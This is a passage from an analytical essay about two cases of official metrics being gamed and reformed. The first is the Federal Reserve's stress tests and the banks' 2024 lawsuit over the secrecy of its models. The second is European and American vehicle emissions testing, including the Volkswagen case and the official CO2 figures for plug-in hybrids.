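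The simulation covers about two years, and the Fed uses the bank's lowest ratio in that time to set its stress capital buffer. The formula in the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) subtracts the lowest ratio from the starting ratio and adds four quarters of planned dividends. The example bank's ratio falls by 3.2 percentage points, so if it plans dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.7%. The buffer can't be lower than 2.5%, even if the formula gives a smaller number.

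The buffer is added to a minimum ratio of 4.5%, so the example bank needs 8.2%. The largest banks need more because they also face a surcharge for their size and importance. A bank that falls short faces automatic limits on shareholder payouts and bonuses. For the example bank, one percentage point of buffer equals $10 billion of capital.

### What the banks objected to

Earlier complaints from banks had helped to create the stress capital buffer. Under the system that began in 2011, the Fed could block a bank's payouts if it thought the bank planned its capital poorly, even if the bank passed the numerical test. Banks called this judgement subjective and complained that the test was separate from their ordinary capital requirements, according to a speech by Fed governor Michael Barr, who worked on the first stress test at the Treasury in 2009 (Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and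 Credibility of Stress Testing*). In 2020 the Fed gave up this veto and let the test result directly set part of each bank's capital requirement, the stress capital buffer.

That change gave the banks a legal argument four years later. American agencies generally have to publish a draft of a binding rule and invite comments before they adopt it. In the Bank Policy Institute's *Complaint* (2024), five industry groups argued that the Fed's models and scenarios were binding rules because they determined how much capital a bank must hold. The groups accepted the buffer itself but objected that the Fed kept its models secret, that it published scenarios without taking comments first, and that requirements swung unpredictably from year to year.

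The stress test results did swing from year to year. The projected fall in the banks' combined capital ratio went from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.8 in 2025, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. Individual banks saw larger changes, such as Goldman Sachs, whose capital buffer dropped from 6.2% to 3.4% in 2025. Such a change can reflect a mix of shifts in the bank's own business, a different scenario and revised models, and outsiders had no good way to separate the three.

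The Fed had considered publishing its models in 2019 but decided against it, because banks might use them to change their results without changing their risks. The industry groups replied that Fed supervisors could stop a bank from doing this. They also argued that if a bank could change its results this way, the model had a flaw, which outside experts could help fix if the model were public. This is a good argument if the experts find the flaw before the banks do, but a bank that finds it first can profit by keeping quiet.

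### From the lawsuit to the final rules

On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek comments on "significant changes" to the test, citing "the evolving legal landscape". The industry groups welcomed this but sued the next day, because their time to challenge the Fed's 2019 and 2020 decisions would run out in February.

In March 2025 the groups asked the court for a judgement without a trial, and in April the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. On 23 May both sides asked the court to pause the case. The Fed agreed to disclose its models by the end of September, according to the trade publication Risk.net's *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*. The court later extended the pause to 15 October, and on 1 October the parties asked for another extension, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Plaintiffs, Fed seek extension of court stay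 in stress test lawsuit* (2025).

The Fed's governors voted for the main proposal on 24 October 2025. It committed the Fed to publishing full documentation of its models every year and to taking comments on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. ABA Banking Journal reported that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported the changes but was disappointed that it had taken a lawsuit to get them. Barr was the only governor to vote against the changes.

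In February 2026 the Fed froze every bank's capital buffer until 2027 so it could first use public comments to improve its models (Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026)). It still ran the test that summer, and the 32 banks' capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, the smallest decline since the 2020 reform. The result did not change any bank's capital requirement.

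The Fed passed the final rules by six votes to one, and they closely follow the proposals, according to 鲍's report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Fed will take comments every year on the scenarios and on material model changes. It will test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks instead of one, and count the larger loss. It will start averaging results in 2028, so that the average includes only results from models that have been open to comment.

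The banks seem to have won all this without a court ruling that secret models were illegal. In August 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the groups that sued, still listed Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve as pending on its website. The latest entry there was the pause of May 2025.

Anyone can now look for mistakes in the Fed's published models, which is an improvement. But the public gained less than the banks did. Banks file the detailed data on their loans and trades confidentially, so outsiders can't use the models to recompute a bank's result, as the bank itself can.

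### What averaging does

The Fed averages the fall in a bank's ratio over two years and then adds the current year's dividends. Suppose the example bank's ratio fell by 2.2 points in the previous year's test and 3.2 points in the current year's. The average fall is 2.7 points, and adding the current year's dividends of 0.5% gives a buffer of 3.2%, compared with 3.7% without averaging.

The Fed expects the reforms to reduce the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about 50%. Simple arithmetic gives the same number. Call the fall in this year's test x₃ and the falls in the two previous tests x₂ and x₁. Without averaging, the buffer changes by x₃ − x₂ from last year to this year, if dividends stay the same. With averaging, it changes by

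(x₃ + x₂)/2 − (x₂ + x₁)/2 = (x₃ − x₁)/2.

When each year's result is averaged with the previous year's, the average changes from one year to the next by half the difference between results two years apart. If the results vary at random around a steady level, results two years apart typically differ by as much as results one year apart, so averaging cuts the typical annual change in half.

But averaging also halves the first-year response to a real increase in risk. If the example bank made riskier loans and its projected fall rose from 2.2 to 4.2 points and stayed there, its buffer would rise by only one point in the first year instead of two. Until the next year's test, the bank would have $10 billion less capital than the latest test alone would require. Averaging makes sense if most of the yearly swings are noise, and the Fed has the best data for checking whether they are.

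Averaging can also lower the requirement for a bank close to the 2.5% floor. Suppose a bank's projected fall alternates between 1.0 and 3.0 points, and dividends add 0.5 points. Its buffer would alternate between 2.5% and 3.5% without averaging, a mean of 3.0%, but would be 2.5% every year with averaging. Only banks whose results cross the floor benefit this way, so the effect on the whole system may be small.

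Even if requirements stay the same, banks may hold less capital. They keep some capital above the required amount in case the next test goes badly, and both sides expect them to keep less once the test is more predictable. In the lawsuit, the industry groups called this extra capital a waste that reduced lending. Barr sees it as protection in a crisis. If the example bank cut its extra capital from 1 percentage point to half a point, it would have $5 billion less to absorb losses.

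### The $115 billion estimate

Besides disclosing the models, the Fed changed them. Barr objected most specifically to three revised models, which estimate losses on loans, on trading and from operational problems. If the Fed had used them in the 2024 or 2025 test, projected capital ratios would have been about 1 percentage point higher, equivalent to roughly $115 billion of capital (Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*).

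One change removes regional variation from the Fed's estimate of mortgage losses. To see why this could matter, suppose that borrowers default only if their home loses more than 35% of its value. If the model applies a 30% fall in prices to the whole country, nobody defaults. If prices instead fall by 45% in half the country and by 15% in the other half, the average is still 30%, but half the borrowers default. Under another change, the Fed's estimate of operational losses no longer depends on how bad the economy gets in the scenario.

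If the projected ratio were one point higher, the example bank's buffer would fall from 3.7% to 2.7%. A 2.9% buffer would fall by only 0.4 points, to the 2.5% floor, so total required capital would fall by less than $115 billion.

The Fed replied that a fourth revised model, which projects revenue, would largely offset the other three. Barr reported this argument but doubted that the offset would last. The new revenue model relies on the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, such as fee income, so banks have a reason to make their estimates more optimistic over time. Barr also criticized the Fed for comparing the old and new models on only two years of tests. Both sides could be right if the offset holds at first and then shrinks.

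The question was still open when the Fed adopted its final rules. On the same day, it asked for comments on a revised model of non-interest income, which is part of the revenue projection. The revision is meant to capture differences in how banks earn money and may well make the model more accurate. But the Fed also said that the reforms would not materially change overall capital requirements, and outsiders can't properly judge that claim until the Fed settles how it will project revenue.

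Other rules may lower capital at the same time. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026), Governor Barr opposed three further proposals, arguing that together with the stress test changes they would reduce the capital that banks need. The overlap makes it harder to tell how much of any later decline in capital comes from the stress test.

### How correct comments can make a test worse

Barr also warned of a "one-way ratchet", in which banks complain about models that overstate their losses and ignore models that understate them. The banks' comments could all be correct and still make the estimated total loss less accurate. Suppose the Fed's models contain ten errors. Five each overstate the example bank's losses by 0.1% of its risk-weighted assets, and five each understate them by the same amount, so the total is right. If the banks point out only the overstatements and the Fed corrects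 them, each corrected part is more accurate, but the total understates the bank's losses by 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, or $5 billion.

The industry groups' example of the value of comments fits this pattern. They pointed out that when the Fed and other regulators published a draft of new capital rules in 2023, not only banks but also small businesses, civil-rights advocates and academics criticised it, and officials promised substantial changes. Most of that criticism was that the draft required too much capital, and the version Barr outlined in September 2024 roughly halved the proposed increase for the largest banks.

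However, the ratchet isn't inevitable. Banks sometimes compete, and a bank that mainly lends to households might gladly tell the Fed that it underestimates trading losses. Academics and campaign groups can comment too. *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Kyle Campbell, 2026) reports that Bowman highlighted two provisions of the final framework that came from public comments. Unless the Fed makes both market shocks milder, using two also works against the ratchet, because the Fed counts the larger of the two losses, which is higher on average than the loss from either shock alone.

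The Fed could reduce the bias by looking for understated losses as hard as the banks look for overstated ones. That would take staff, and Barr doubted that the Fed had enough even to publish the models, answer comments and run the test every year.

### Models that stop changing

A model that the Fed can change only after a round of comments may not keep up with changes at the banks it tests. If banks began to make a new kind of risky loan, the Fed would have to design a model for it, publish the change and consider the comments before using the model in a test. Barr feared that this would make the test rigid.

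Governor Barr saw the 2026 freeze on capital buffers as the first sign that the tests were weakening. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), he objected that the Fed was leaving buffers at "outdated levels". The freeze is weak evidence, though, because it was meant to last a year and new buffers would probably not have raised total requirements, since the 2026 test was slightly easier for the banks as a group than the one before. It did spare any individual bank whose risks had grown from a higher requirement. According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, Governor Lisa Cook saw an advantage in the freeze, because banks that saw the draft scenarios early could otherwise have adjusted their balance sheets to suit them.

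Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them, are a much stronger warning. In the 2000s their regulator used a stress test to set how much capital they needed, and it had published the details of the model in its rules. Both companies still met the requirement in early 2008, but the government had to take control of them that September.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen examined the part of that test that predicted defaults and early repayments on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. They found two main problems, each of which led the test to seriously underestimate the companies' losses in the housing crash. The regulator never updated the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, although the mortgage market changed a great deal, and the scenario assumed too mild a fall in house prices.

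A regulator can publish a model and still update it, so publication alone did not cause this failure. The new Fed rules at least require fresh documentation and scenarios every year. But a regulator that must defend every important change in public has a reason to delay changes, especially in good years, when losses are low and a tougher model looks unnecessary. The Fed could guard against this by publishing how well each model predicted banks' actual losses, which would put pressure on it to replace outdated models.

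### Gaming and the case for a secret model

Barr compared full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". Suppose the Fed's model predicts that banks would lose 4% on both office and warehouse loans in a recession, but the true loss on office loans would be 8%. A bank that can see the model could move $50 billion from warehouse loans to office loans and charge higher interest for the extra risk. Its true loss in a recession would rise by $2 billion, but its projected loss would stay the same. This is an example of Goodhart's law. If ten banks made the same move, they would lose an extra $20 billion in the same recession, and they might all try to sell the same kind of loans at the same time.

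Secrecy did not prevent gaming either. In the late 2010s some banks bought short-term hedges that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They offered little real protection, because a bank would have had to keep renewing them at soaring prices as a recession approached. The banks did this without seeing the Fed's models, because they needed to know only the general shape of the scenario. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem, as the industry groups said they could, but the banks benefited in the meantime.

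Research also found some window dressing by banks when the models were secret. Cornett, Minnick and colleagues (2020), in *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, found that tested banks raised their capital ratios relative to other banks in the quarter when the test began, then let them fall back. The new rules could make this harder or easier, depending on whether the Fed publishes its draft scenarios before or after the date on which it measures banks' balance sheets. The Fed proposed to move that date from 31 December to 30 September, to leave time for comments on the scenarios (Federal Reserve, 2025). If it publishes the drafts only after 30 September, banks can't rearrange their assets to fit them.

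Keeping the model secret also has a drawback, because a bank may avoid useful lending for fear of failing the test. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) weighs this against gaming. In an invented example, a bank can make 100 loans and knows that 80 are sound and 20 are reckless. The Fed's model classifies 90% of each group correctly, so it would pass 72 sound loans and two reckless ones. Each loan that passes earns the bank $1 million, even a reckless one, because other people would bear most of the losses in a crisis. Each loan that fails brings a penalty.

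If the Fed publishes the model, the bank makes exactly the 74 loans that pass. If the model is secret, the bank has to rely on its own knowledge of each loan. A sound loan has a 90% chance of passing, so it is worth making if the penalty is below $9 million. A reckless loan has a 10% chance, so it is worth making only if the penalty is below about $110,000.

| Penalty for a loan that fails | Loans made with a secret model | Loans made with a published model |
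|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 80 sound, none reckless | 72 sound, 2 reckless |
| $10 million | None | 72 sound, 2 reckless |

Secrecy does better with the moderate penalty and much worse with the severe one. The regulator could also encourage lending by making a secret test easier to pass, but Leitner and Williams show that some disclosure can still be best, for example when a shortage of capital would not be too costly. A shortage at one of the largest American banks could be extremely costly, so the theory probably favours keeping at least part of the model secret for those banks.

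Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018), in *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests*, found that banks subject to the Fed's stress tests reduced their lending, particularly to riskier borrowers. That could mean the tests were working, or that banks had become too cautious. The study can't show how much of the reduction came from the tests' secrecy, because banks would also have had reason to avoid risky borrowers under a published test that treated such loans harshly.

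### Banks' own stress tests

Large banks also have to run their own stress tests and publish a summary of the results. They calculate their losses with their own models, but they must use the Fed's recession scenario.

In 2023 Bank of America and Citigroup both announced that their own stress test results differed from the Fed's and that they were asking the Fed why. Bank of America asked about gains and losses on securities, and Citigroup asked about non-interest income, on which the Fed sought comments again in 2026. Neither bank could find the cause on its own because the Fed's models were secret. Publishing the models should make such disputes much quicker to resolve, which is one of the clearest benefits of the reforms.

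Europe's experience shows why the Fed shouldn't let the banks' own results set the buffer. In the European Union's stress tests, banks calculate their losses with their own models and supervisors check the results. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) compared the 2014 and 2016 tests and found that the banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario also reduced their losses most by changing their models. The share prices of those banks also rose more, apparently because investors expected the lower losses to reduce capital requirements, and not mainly because they thought the loans had become safer. The banks appear to have adjusted the numbers in their own favour even though they had to use an official scenario and supervisors checked their results.

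Barr's last main worry was that banks would stop investing in their own models and copy the Fed's, creating a "model monoculture". If every bank used the same model, they would all miss the same risks. Banks must run their own tests, which limits this danger, but they get no reward for building a model that finds more losses than the Fed's. Outsiders can watch for copying in the banks' published results. If these move much closer to the Fed's over the next few years, particularly on individual kinds of loan, the banks are probably using similar models.

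### Separating the test from the requirement

Barr wanted to keep the models secret by no longer using the test to set each bank's buffer. The Fed would still test each bank every year and publish the result. The legal case for publishing the models would disappear, since they would no longer determine a binding requirement. The Fed could change them at any time and test banks against several kinds of crisis, such as high inflation combined with a recession, or the failure of a large hedge fund.

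Barr would set the buffers by ordinary regulation to keep total capital up. Most banks below the largest group would have a buffer of 2.5%. The largest banks with big trading businesses would need more, based on their trading risks. If the tests repeatedly showed that these buffers were too low or too high, the Fed could revise them after taking comments.

Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, reportedly also wants the Fed to stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it as a flexible way to find weaknesses. Banks would gain less from gaming such a test, although they would still want to look good in public. The Fed could also make the test harsher without having to defend a higher capital requirement.

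The main disadvantage of a fixed buffer is that it ignores differences between banks. Two banks of the same size would have the same 2.5% buffer even if the test projected losses three times as large at one of them, and the riskier bank would have less reason to change its business. Outsiders would also have to trust the Fed's published results without seeing the models. The Fed has less to gain from a flattering result than a bank does, but a regulator can be reluctant to announce that the banks it supervises are weak.

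Barr would address the first problem by letting the Fed order an individual bank to hold more capital in exceptional cases, based partly on its test result. The bank could challenge the order in court, and the Fed might then have to justify a binding requirement with a secret model. Banks sued over this use of secret models in 2024.

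## What changed vehicle emissions tests: industry objections or outside measurement?

A third view of how official metrics improve is that regulators change them when someone outside the company measures the same thing and gets a very different answer. On this view, what companies say about the metrics matters little. Vehicle emissions are a good test because carmakers, unlike Waymo and the banks, defended the official laboratory number and disputed the figures that other people measured on the road.

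Outside measurement exposed Volkswagen and gave European regulators their reason for introducing a new laboratory test and an on-road test. It had much less influence on how strict the new rules were. Governments loosened the on-road limit before it took effect. In November 2026, the European Commission proposed postponing a correction for plug-in hybrids, although the gap between their official and real emissions had grown every year since measurements began.

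### The old laboratory cycle

Before selling a type of car in the EU, a carmaker needs official approval for it, which includes an emissions test. Until 2017 this test was the New European Driving Cycle. Every car was put on rollers in a laboratory and followed the same pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes, covering the equivalent of 11 km. It accelerated gently, averaged 34 km/h and reached 120 km/h only briefly. Any laboratory could repeat the test. But *From Laboratory to Road* (2014), a study by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, pointed out that the cycle was not originally designed to measure average fuel consumption.

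The rules also left carmakers a lot of freedom to game the test legally. They could fit tyres that rolled unusually easily, or charge the battery beforehand so that the engine had less work to do. The ICCT study concluded that manufacturers appeared to be using such "permitted flexibilities", and added that its findings were not meant to incriminate them.

The ICCT compared the official figures with drivers' actual fuel use, partly using data from Spritmonitor, a German website where people log their mileage and fuel. Carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions are proportional to the fuel a car burns, so the same percentage gap applies to both. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, calculate that real emissions exceeded official ones by 4% for cars registered in 2001 and by about 37% for cars registered in 2016. A car officially rated at 5 litres per 100 km would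 have used 5.2 litres if registered in 2001 and nearly 6.9 if registered in 2016. ICCT (2016) had earlier estimated a larger gap, 42% for 2015, and found that less than half of the reduction in official emissions since 2001 had happened in practice.

The growth of the gap between tested and actual fuel use is better evidence of gaming than its size. If the test were unrealistic but carmakers did not design cars to do well on it, it should understate fuel use by roughly the same percentage every year. Some of the growth may have an innocent explanation, such as the spread of engines that switch off when the car is standing still. These save more fuel in a test with long stops than on an open road.

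In the United States the gap grew much less. In Brave New Europe's *ICCT* (2017), the ICCT's Uwe Tietge linked the slower growth to independent tests of cars already on the road, which had been standard practice there for years. The comparison suggests that independent testing helped, but the two countries also used different laboratory procedures, and American checks failed to detect Volkswagen's cheating for seven years.

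### Why a known test invites design to the test

American regulators had seen a similar problem with truck engines in the 1990s. According to The Regulatory Review, the official laboratory test measured emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. The engines passed, but after some time on the road, their computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix in a way that made the engines more responsive but weakened emissions control.

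The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued the leading manufacturers in 1998, and they agreed to pay $83 million, the EPA's largest enforcement settlement at the time. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, call the case "eerily similar" to Volkswagen's.

In practice, carmakers comply with clean-air laws by passing a test. Cutting nitrogen oxides, a group of pollutants that harm the lungs, can reduce a diesel car's fuel economy or use up a fluid that the owner has to refill. If the test conditions are fixed and public, engineers can design the car to cut these emissions only under those conditions and avoid the drawbacks the rest of the time. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* compares this to "teaching to the test". Banks that can see the Federal Reserve's stress test models have the same opportunity to tailor their behavior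 to the test.

A regulator can respond by making the test harder to recognise. A car's computer can easily detect that the front wheels are spinning while the steering wheel stays still, but an official test drive through a city would be much harder to distinguish from the owner's drive to work.

### The West Virginia study

The study that exposed Volkswagen was small. Representatives of Horiba, a maker of measuring equipment, first approached West Virginia University's emissions centre about a project for the ICCT in November 2012 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The university proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

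Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, all diesels, using portable equipment that analysed the exhaust while the cars were driven. The routes covered typical driving conditions around California's large cities, and one car also travelled nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, mostly on highways. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, two of the cars were also tested at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory.

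On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The limit was 0.07 grams per mile, so the worse car emitted about 1 to 2.5 grams per mile. Both Volkswagens met the limit in the state laboratory, so broken parts were an unlikely explanation. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so a diesel could usually meet it in ordinary driving.

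Volkswagen told regulators that the results came from technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 it began a recall of about 500,000 American cars for a software update. The California board tested updated cars the next spring and found that they still polluted far too much on the road. The board and the EPA then said they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the excess emissions. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software fully turned on the emissions controls only during the official test, and the EPA announced the violation on 18 September.

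This is the best evidence for the third view, because no company had complained about the official test and Volkswagen's own account was false. But Volkswagen's admission came about 16 months after the university's report, and only when the company stood to lose a year's sales. A presentation by West Virginia University (2019) fairly credits the ICCT with initiating the work, the university with investigating, and the California board with having "carried the torch". It also says that "serendipity played a major role". The work relied on a $69,000 grant, and a regulator that wants to catch similar cases should not depend on luck and a grant of that size.

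The university later tested five Jeep and Ram diesels made by Fiat Chrysler. In a statement carried by Automotive Testing Technology International, the company said that the work appeared to come from a law firm suing it, that the university would not discuss its methods, and that on-road results might not be comparable with the EPA's laboratory procedures. These objections were reasonable, since traffic, hills and weather all affect emissions, and a study paid for by one side of a lawsuit deserves extra scrutiny. However, *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars* (Besch, Chalagalla and Carder) also reported tests on laboratory rollers, so readers could compare the same vehicles in both settings. In 2022 Fiat Chrysler's American company pleaded guilty to conspiracy over the emissions of these engines.

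### Europe's two new tests

Europe replaced its old cycle with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure, which is longer and faster and has stricter rules on preparing the car. It became compulsory for new types of car in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. ICCT (2015) had urged the EU to introduce it by 2017 and predicted it would halve the gap. The ICCT also wanted inspectors to test production cars chosen at random, since a carmaker can prepare the car it submits for approval.

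The prediction was about right, and perhaps too cautious. In drivers' logs, the gap was about 8% for cars from 2018, according to earlier ICCT work, and 11% to 12% for cars from 2021 to 2023, according to the analysis by Díaz and colleagues. The ICCT's Peter Mock had warned in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) that the new procedure contained "new loopholes" that could let the gap grow again, and it has slowly begun to grow.

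The improvement came after many years in which official figures overstated progress. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2024) compared new combustion and hybrid cars from 2009 and 2022, converting the later official figures to the old test cycle. Official emissions fell from 146 to 118 grams per kilometre, a drop of 19.5%, while real-world emissions fell from 172 to 162, or 5.8%. The ICCT had published annual evidence of the gap for years before the new cycle was introduced, so if outside measurement influenced the regulator, it did so slowly.

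The second new test takes place on public roads. The car drives through towns and on country roads and motorways for 90 minutes to two hours, carrying portable equipment that measures its emissions. Its emissions of nitrogen oxides and particles must stay below set limits, but the test sets no limit for CO2.

The Commission had a working group on this test well before the Volkswagen scandal. In October 2014 the ICCT published on-road results for 15 recent diesel cars, covering 97 trips and 6,400 km (ICCT 2014). On average the cars emitted about seven times the European limit for nitrogen oxides. All but one of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to the working group, so the people drafting the test already had outside evidence that laboratory results understated emissions on the road. The scandal added urgency and public attention.

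### How governments loosened the on-road limit

The European laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The on-road rules multiply that limit by an allowance called a conformity factor. Portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory, so some allowance makes sense. If the equipment can be wrong by 20%, for example, a car that emits 75 mg/km might measure 90 and fail unfairly.

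The Commission proposed a factor of 1.6, to be lowered later to 1.2. Carmakers lobbied for higher factors and more time. In October 2015, weeks after Volkswagen's admission, representatives of the member states voted instead for 2.1 from 2017 and 1.5 from 2020. The EU later reduced the 1.5 factor to 1.43.

| Stage | Factor | On-road limit for nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, first stage | 1.6 | 128 mg/km |
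| Adopted, first stage | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Commission's proposal, second stage | 1.2 | 96 mg/km |
| Adopted, second stage, after the later reduction | 1.43 | 114.4 mg/km |

Measurement error can't justify all of the first factor, since the Commission itself planned to use 1.2 within a few years. Most of the allowance gave carmakers time to fix or sell models they had designed for the laboratory. It weakened the reform but still required large cuts from the worst models. A diesel that emitted seven times the limit, or 560 mg/km, would have had to cut its emissions by 70% to reach 168 mg/km.

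In February 2016 the European Parliament voted 323 to 317 against vetoing the decision. Paris, Brussels and Madrid then sued, because they wanted to restrict polluting cars to improve their air. In December 2018 the EU's General Court sided with the cities, ruling that the Commission had in effect raised the legal limit from 80 to 168 mg/km, a change that required full legislation by the Parliament and the member states.

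Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, and in January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the judgment because the cities had no standing to challenge the rule. It therefore did not decide whether the allowance was lawful. By then the first factor had expired. In 2023 the EU adopted a factor of 1.1, or 88 mg/km, for newly approved cars, which suggests that the larger allowances were not a permanent technical necessity.

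### The assumed share of electric driving

A plug-in hybrid runs on a battery charged from the mains, and on a combustion engine when the battery is empty. Its official CO2 figure depends on the utility factor, which is the share of its distance that the regulator assumes it drives on electricity. A car that emits 150 g/km on petrol and nothing on electricity has an official figure of 22.5 g/km (0.15 × 150) if the assumed share is 85%, and 75 g/km if it is 50%.

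The regulator calculates the share from the car's electric range. Let d be that range and D a constant in the rules, and write x = d/D. The assumed share is

1 − exp(−(26.25x − 38.94x² − 631.05x³ + …)),

with ten terms in the inner bracket. A longer range raises the share, and a larger D lowers it. The constant was 800 km until the EU decided on a two-step correction. The first step raised it to 2,200 km, from January 2025 for newly launched models and later for the rest. The second would raise it to 4,260 km. T&E's *Making PHEVs count*, from the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E), notes that the Commission had tightened an earlier draft that left most of the gap in place until the end of the decade.

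The German environmental research institute Öko-Institut (2025) estimated how much real fuel consumption would still exceed the official figure at each step. The table also gives the formula's results for the example car, which has an electric range of 80 km.

| Constant D | Assumed electric share | Official CO2 of the example car | Average gap that remains across real cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 km | 86% | 20 g/km | Over 300% |
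| 2,200 km | 59% | 62 g/km | About 100% |
| 4,260 km | 38% | 93 g/km | About 40% |

Öko-Institut calculated that a constant of 7,200 km would reduce the gap between official and real-world emissions to about 20%, close to the figure for ordinary combustion cars. Even the second step would therefore have left the official figures for plug-in hybrids too low.

Zero is also too low a figure for electric driving, because the engine in many hybrids starts when the driver accelerates hard, even if the battery is full. In a fuller analysis, Öko-Institut (2025) found that the cars averaged at least 64 g/km no matter how often their owners charged them. If the example car emits 64 g/km in battery mode and drives half its distance that way, it averages 107 g/km instead of 75.

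### What on-board fuel meters found

Since 2021, new combustion cars and plug-in hybrids in the EU have had to carry a meter that records their lifetime fuel use and mileage. Garages read the meters during servicing, and some cars transmit the data wirelessly. Since 2023, inspectors have also read the meters at periodic inspections if the owner agrees. Carmakers and governments send the results to the European Commission, and the European Environment Agency publishes them.

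Díaz and colleagues used records from about 8 million cars registered from 2021 to 2023. For combustion cars, including hybrids without a plug, the gap between road emissions and official figures rose only from 18% to 19%. For plug-in hybrids it rose from 265% to 401%, so the average 2023 model emitted five times its official figure. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that 220,000 plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 averaged 145 g/km on the road and 24 g/km in the official test. Combustion cars averaged 169 g/km on the road, only 24 g/km more than the plug-in hybrids.

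T&E campaigns for electric cars, but the data come from an EU agency. Carmakers might object that the agency's sample over-represents cars that owners take in for servicing or that transmit wirelessly. That could shift the average somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a sixfold gap. Carmakers also fit the meters and pass on much of the data, and if they were tempted to manipulate the records, it would be to make the gap smaller. For combustion cars, the meters show a larger gap than the drivers' own logs.

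Because of the error, Europe's climate targets have cut emissions by less than officially reported. Díaz and colleagues estimate that the official average for new cars fell by 28% from 2018 to 2023, while real emissions fell by 15%. Almost all of the real decline came from battery-electric cars. Among cars with an engine, official emissions fell by 16% and real emissions by 1%.

### The carmakers' case for keeping the old assumption

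Carmakers had a strong financial reason to oppose the second correction. Each company must keep the average official CO2 of its new cars below a target, which is about 93.6 g/km across the EU for 2025 to 2029. For each gram over the target, a company is fined €95 per car sold, according to the blogger LeRaffl (2026), in *Good on Paper*. For example, a company might sell a million cars a year, including 100,000 of the example hybrid, and exactly meet its target. If the official figure for that hybrid rose from 62 to 93 g/km, the company's average would rise by 3.1 g/km and it would owe about €295 million. The correction would first have covered only newly approved models, so the cost would have built up gradually, and the company could have avoided it by selling more electric cars.

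In proposed amendments from February 2026, the European carmakers' association ACEA argued that the correction relied on "incomplete or methodologically immature data". In the same document, it opposed extra checks of CO2 from cars in use, partly because, it said, the fuel meters already provided continuous monitoring. These positions are not strictly contradictory, because a meter can measure fuel accurately even if the sample of drivers is unrepresentative. But ACEA cited the meters as a reason to avoid a new test while questioning the data that would raise its members' official emissions.

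A second objection was that drivers, not cars, cause much of the gap. The heads of ACEA and the car suppliers' association made this argument in a letter to the Commission's president, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (Källenius and Zink, 2026). They gave electric driving shares of about 15% in Romania and almost 50% in Scandinavia, and concluded that governments should improve charging instead of penalising the technology. They may be right about charging, but the official figure is meant to estimate emissions regardless of who is responsible for them. Even the highest share in the letter is below the 59% that the 2025 formula assumes for a car with an 80 km range, though part of the difference is because some cars on the road have shorter ranges.

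The letter also argued that the technology was improving, citing an average electric range of 78.4 km for plug-in hybrids sold in 2024, about 10 km more than a year earlier. Over the same year, real emissions rose from 138 to 145 g/km in the meter data that T&E used. T&E's *Still smoking*, published in October 2026, attributed the widening gap largely to heavier and more powerful models with electric motors too weak for them. The official number can therefore improve while the cars emit more, although one year of data can't show that longer range is useless. T&E found that longer range in upgraded models had offset three-quarters of the rise in official CO2 from the first correction.

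The letter's remaining arguments concerned jobs, investment and policy, not measurement. Some EU rules class a car as low-emission if its official figure is below 50 g/km, and the letter warned that most plug-in hybrids would no longer qualify. By the formula, the example car would need a range of about 103 km to qualify after the first correction and 199 km after the second. Governments may have good reasons to protect an industry from such a jump, but they could do that openly by changing the threshold or the fine, and leave the emissions estimate accurate. The carmakers instead asked to keep the inaccurate estimate. A leaked industry paper, described in The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*, called for dropping the correction and also for a weaker climate target for 2035.

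### The proposed freeze

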